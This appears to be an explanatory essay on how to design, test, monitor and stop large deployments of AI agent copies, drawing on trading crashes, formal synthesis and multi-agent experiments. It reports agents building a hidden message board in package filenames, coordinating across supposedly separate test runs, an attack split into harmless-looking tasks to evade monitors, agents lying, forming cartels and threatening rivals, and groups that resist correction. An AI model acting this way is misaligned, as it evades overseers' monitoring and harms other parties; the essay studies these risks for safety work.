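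Rare failures can also start outbreaks. In the first example, 10,000 copies produced about one failure a day. If those failures could spread with R = 2, most days would bring an outbreak that reached thousands of copies. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes copies that fail by chance, spread the failure to others, and recover by correcting themselves. Faster recovery lowers R, because an affected copy has less time to affect others. According to the paper, testing how often a single copy accepts a harmful message isn't enough to determine R. Repeated contacts, shared causes and limits on what copies may do all change R, so each deployment needs its own estimate.

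Spread can also be very uneven in ways an average doesn't show. In a simulated outbreak in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading, and the top three directly affected 19, 16 and 12 others. R fell below 1 as unaffected agents became scarce, so someone who measured R only late in the outbreak could mistake a fault that had already reached most of the group for one that could not spread.

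### What happened when trading programs reacted to each other

Harm can spread through agents that work as designed. For example, a trading agent may sell because it believes a false post, and others may then sell because the price has fallen. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calls this propagation without compromise.

Something similar happened with older software on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official report on this "flash crash", by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that a large automated sale had triggered it in an already nervous market. An investment company had programmed its software to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

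High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts, then traded them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. The report concluded that interaction between automated programs can quickly leave a market with few willing buyers.

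These programs had different owners and strategies, so variety alone doesn't prevent such a feedback loop. Copies could strengthen the loop because more of them would react in the same way at the same moment. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes market simulations in which language-model agents' trades became more correlated as the models became more capable. When the agents relied on the same misleading information, the market could become less stable than one whose traders acted at random.

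Copies that are supposed to be identical can also cause harm when they differ. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent out faulty orders for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had installed new code on only seven of the firm's eight servers. New orders activated an old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that they had been filled. Testing any of the other seven servers would not have revealed this fault.

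## How can a mass deployment be designed and tested so that small trials are informative?

The cutoff theorems take a finished template and give the number of copies to check. A designer can instead start by choosing a form of communication with a small, known cutoff, then build a template that works with that many copies and run as many as needed.

### Building a template at the cutoff size

*Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) automates this approach with a method that constructs a template satisfying a list of required properties. The main example is an arbiter, which shares access to a resource among any number of clients. Every client that requests access must eventually get it, and no two clients may have it at once. Each copy of the template serves one client, and the copies form a ring and pass around a token that carries no data. The cutoff is four because the second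 requirement involves two different copies.

The method first limits the template to very few states. It then expresses the requirements for a small ring as logical constraints on the template and passes them to a solver. If the solver finds no solution, the method allows more states and tries again. For the arbiter, the solver took about 5.5 seconds to find a template with two states. A copy without the token waits, and a copy with the token gives its client access and then passes the token on. This template works in a ring of 10,000, although the solver considered only four copies. A ring of five took the solver about 100 seconds, so designing directly for thousands would be impractical.

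The search finds a suitable template if one exists but runs forever if none does. Jacobs and Bloem prove that for requirements that relate two copies, no algorithm can always determine whether one exists. If the cutoff depends on the template's number of states, as in guarded protocols, the search must also recalculate the cutoff each time it allows another state.

*Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov, 2014) applied the method to the AMBA bus, which connects processors, memory and devices on a chip. With earlier tools, the time needed and the size of the result rose steeply with the number of devices. This method took about an hour to produce a component with 14 states that works for any number of devices.

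The original specification gives the bus to a default device as soon as no other device requests it. In a ring, a component can't do this until it receives the token, so the researchers weakened the rule. The default device also needed its own template, which the solver found only after they shortened the bursts of data it handles. They also had to do several steps by hand.

Waiting for a token would take agents much more time. If each of 5,000 copies held it for a tenth of a second, a full round would take more than eight minutes.

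### Design rules and their costs

Nobody can construct a language model this way, but a developer can choose a harness and channels between copies that make small trials more informative.

Designers can limit messages to a few fixed meanings instead of allowing free text. Suppose the harness has ten states and lets a copy check only whether some other copy is in a given state. The cutoff for guarded protocols is then 12 copies, regardless of how the models reason. But the copies can't report a problem that nobody foresaw, or pool what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two investments, when each agent knew facts that the others didn't. The agents could find the better option only by sharing those facts, which fixed messages might not allow.

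A narrow channel doesn't prevent every kind of coordination either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods in the same market. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Avoiding general broadcast keeps a fault from reaching every copy at once, but it also slows useful news. If each copy can write to only five others, a warning needs at least six steps to reach 10,000 copies, and any copy on the way may distort it. An order from the operator to stop should be an exception, sent directly to every copy on a channel that no copy can write to.

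Limits should be set in the harness, where they can be proven to hold whatever the model does. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. Allowing each copy one request a minute would reduce that rate by a factor of 1,800. But 5,000 copies could still send 83 requests a second, so the harness also needs a limit on the total. These limits may delay urgent requests.

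A fee can sometimes replace a fixed limit. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest charging agents for adding text to a shared database, with a fee that rises the more the text repeats what is already there. They acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful, so the right fee would depend on the task.

When several options are equally good, the harness should choose between them at random. Leaving the choice to the model may not work, since the agents in Chong and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored the random numbers they received. Random names and starting times also help. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Randomness makes failures harder to reproduce unless the harness records each draw. It also sends some copies to a worse option if the options aren't equal.

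Using several models can prevent one flaw from affecting every copy. But the developer then has to test each model and how the models interact, and may have to include weaker ones. The benefit may also be small, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The case for variety is stronger for monitors. Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from another family, because whatever misleads the agents could otherwise mislead the monitor too.

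### Ten thousand copies in groups of 20

Suppose a developer divides 10,000 copies into 500 groups of 20. If the groups can't affect one another, the deployment is 500 separate runs of a system that the developer can test at full size, and failures that require more than 20 copies can't occur.

The developer still needs many trials. Even after 300 group-days without a failure, each group could still have a 1% daily chance of failing, which would mean about five failures a day across 500 groups. To show with 95% confidence that the 500 groups average fewer than one failure a week, the developer needs about 10,500 group-days without a failure, or three weeks with 500 isolated groups.

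Groups usually have to exchange something to be useful, and trials of isolated groups cover the deployment only if the fault can't spread between groups through these exchanges. In the earlier example of copies that pool their permissions in pairs, a group of 20 can raise a copy to level 4 at most, because level 5 takes 32 copies. Every isolated trial would therefore be safe. But if the level-4 copies of different groups can meet, 64 of them are enough to produce a copy at level 10, which can delete the database. A trial with two linked groups would reveal that permissions can cross the link, because it would produce a copy at level 5.

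Testers can also use pairs of groups to check whether a fault would spread through the whole deployment. They plant a fault in one group and see whether it reaches the other. If each group reports to five others, the fault dies out when each link transmits it less than 20% of the time, which keeps the reproduction number below 1. Fourteen trials in a row without transmission establish this with 95% confidence. If every group instead posts to a board that the other 499 read, the chance of transmission to each reader must be below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 such trials to establish. Having each group report to only a few others therefore makes the deployment safer and means that testing it takes far fewer trials. However, these trials cover only the kind of fault the tester planted.

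Tomašev and colleagues propose similar barriers between parts of an agent market. For example, an agent that runs code couldn't directly call one with access to data. It would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. They point out that this safety measure conflicts with usefulness, because agents are valuable only if they can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so could also carry a failure.

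Agents may create links that the developer didn't intend. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents, while attacking Hugging Face during a security evaluation, used filenames in an internal package manager as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these evaluations. Separate groups may also read the same web page or work on the same code, so one misleading text could affect all of them even if they never communicate.

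### Raising the group size in steps

If the copies can't be divided up, the developer can measure how their behaviour changes with group size:

1. Choose sizes that double, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80, and add a few odd numbers.
2. Run several groups of each size, starting some normally and others in a bad state, such as agreement on a false report.
3. Record quantities that could warn of a failure, such as queue lengths, how often copies make the same choice, and the highest access level any copy reaches.
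4. Fit a trend to all sizes except the largest, use it to predict the result for the largest, and compare.
5. State the largest group for which the trend may count as evidence.

Anthropic ran part of such a test by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game for 12 hours. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes ended up in the game. The decline was steep for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, and both left most of them unresolved.

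Newer models completed most of their changes, but a second measure showed that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared much code and still completed most changes. A developer who had recorded only the share of completed changes would have wrongly concluded that the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents were working together. The test measured productivity, but the same method would work for harmful outcomes.

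The form of the trend matters more than any single result. Suppose any given pair of copies has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of overwriting each other's work:

| Copies | Pairs | Average collisions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.019 |
| 40 | 780 | 0.078 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 0.316 |
| 5,000 | 12.5 million | 1,250 |

In the trials, collisions roughly quadrupled each time the number of copies doubled, so they grow with the square of the number of copies. Scaling up from 80 copies on that basis gives the correct figure for 5,000 copies, about 1,250 collisions a day. Assuming that collisions rise in proportion to the number of copies would mean multiplying the figure for 80 copies by 62.5, which gives only about 20 a day.

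Real trials would give a less exact trend. In 100 days, groups of 80 would have about 32 collisions but groups of ten probably none, so the smallest groups would add little information about the trend. If the data fit any power of the group size between 1.7 and 2.3, the forecast for 5,000 copies ranges from about 360 to 4,300 collisions a day. For 160 copies, the highest forecast is only about 1.5 times the lowest. A cautious developer would therefore extrapolate by one doubling at a time and measure again after each, going from 80 copies to 5,000 in six doublings.

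In some trials, shared resources should shrink in proportion to the number of copies. In the earlier example with ten suppliers, a trial with 100 copies can reveal the overload if each supplier has room for 12 orders instead of 1,200. However, small trials exaggerate the effects of chance. Even if the copies choose suppliers at random, each of these small suppliers gets too many orders about one day in five, while such overloads practically never happen at full size.

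This procedure would miss some failures. A trend can't predict a threshold if the quantities the developer records show no sign of it beforehand, as with the first colour change in Lathrop and colleagues' chemical system. Trials with only even numbers of copies miss failures that occur only when one copy is left without a partner, which is why the list above includes odd numbers. Short trials miss failures that develop slowly, and ordinary runs don't show what an attacker could do, however many are sampled.

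The runs may also not be independent. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts those agents had created. A tester who counted such runs as separate trials would overestimate how much evidence they had and underestimate how many agents were interacting.

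### Releasing, watching and stopping the copies

Even the largest trial may be far smaller than the planned deployment. The deployment can then continue the test if operators double the number of copies only after each stage has run long enough to reveal slow failures. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that higher-risk sectors may first need to test agents in a sealed environment, while low-risk ones may not.

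During each stage, the operator has to monitor the group as well as its members. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task could pass a check on its own, so a monitor has to combine all the agents' records to recognise the attack. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for a sudden increase in transactions between agents, a group taking over a resource, and a rapid rise in the number of tools agents create. They recommend keeping the exact alarm thresholds secret, because agents might learn to stay just below them.

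An alarm helps only if the response is fast enough. Suppose a fault has reached 100 of 10,000 copies when the monitor detects it. If the number of affected copies doubles every ten minutes, the operator has about an hour before the fault reaches nearly all of them. If it doubles every ten seconds, the operator has about a minute, so an automatic system has to act first.

Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic responses in several stages, from slowing down particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. To stop everything, an operator must also track work that agents have passed on to others, or it may continue after the original agents have stopped. The operator could give each copy, and any process it starts, a permission that expires after a minute unless the harness renews it. Then even a copy that misses the order to stop can't act for long. But if the renewal system breaks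 down, every copy stops, including those doing essential work. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that anyone who takes over such central controls could disable them or use them as a weapon.

The operator should test whether one copy obeys an order to stop, and also practise stopping whole groups. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can form a group that doesn't. The practice should include stopping copies while they hold locks or are making payments, and checking that they can restart safely.

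### What researchers and governments ask of developers

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticise developers for testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact. They call for tests of how well models cooperate and whether groups of models develop dangerous abilities, such as manipulation, collusion or overriding safeguards. They also want open-ended simulations, and studies that compare test results with real deployments. Without such comparisons, nobody can know how far to trust a trend from small trials. For governance, they propose measures including new forms of documentation, restrictions on development and deployment, and rules on who is liable for harm that several systems cause together.

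Tomašev and colleagues want agents to meet certified standards before they enter a market, and they want testers to attack groups of agents as well as individual ones. Every agent would have a verified legal owner. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without enough safeguards. For harm that no single agent caused, the law could hold a group of agents liable as a whole, somewhat as it does a company. These proposals are for large future networks of agents, and many of them don't yet exist in a usable form.

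The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has also published guidance, *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), which sorts deployments into governance tiers. For agents under "singular governance", it gives controls for failures in how the agents interact and, separately, for failures in how people govern them.

These reports are advisory, so developers can ignore them. Anthropic's experiments show that a developer can run multi-agent tests, though system cards rarely include any. According to Anderson, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report recognises that a model may become misaligned only in certain situations. Anderson finds the report's view of present risks broadly reasonable but thinks it underestimates the danger of many copies failing together. A system card could address this by stating the largest group tested, how the results changed with group size,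 and the maximum number of copies for which the developer considers the results valid.

### Whether aligned agents and ordinary engineering are enough

One could object that mass deployments don't need special methods. Many failures of large groups are familiar problems that engineers already address with locks, request limits, load tests and gradual releases. If each agent is also honest and careful, the remaining problems may be manageable.

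Some of Anthropic's results support this view. In one experiment, three copies of a model had to convert the same program, each into a different language, without knowing about the others. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcibly locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Consistent instructions would have prevented the conflict. Anderson also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is easy to mitigate at present, but Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

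Better models don't remove every group problem. Mythos-class agents often locked out the others before making peace. When groups of four had to combine what they knew, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These groups failed even though no member had a bad goal. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model acting alone.

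Ordinary practice may also need group tests to find the problem. After Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the Vending Bench Arena simulation. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic simply left this training out for Opus 4.8, but the evidence that a change was needed came from one of the few multi-agent tests in use.

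How informative a trial is depends heavily on who controls the other agents. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) agree that safer agents make a safer whole, but they argue that restraint can become a disadvantage. In their example, 100 fishing boats are warned about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that ignore the warning return with the catch. If this keeps happening, the boats that turn back lose out. An operator who runs every copy can avoid such competition by giving them all the same rules and no reward for breaking them. If the copies trade in an open market, the operator can't control the other agents, and trials of any size are informative only while those agents behave much as they did during the test.
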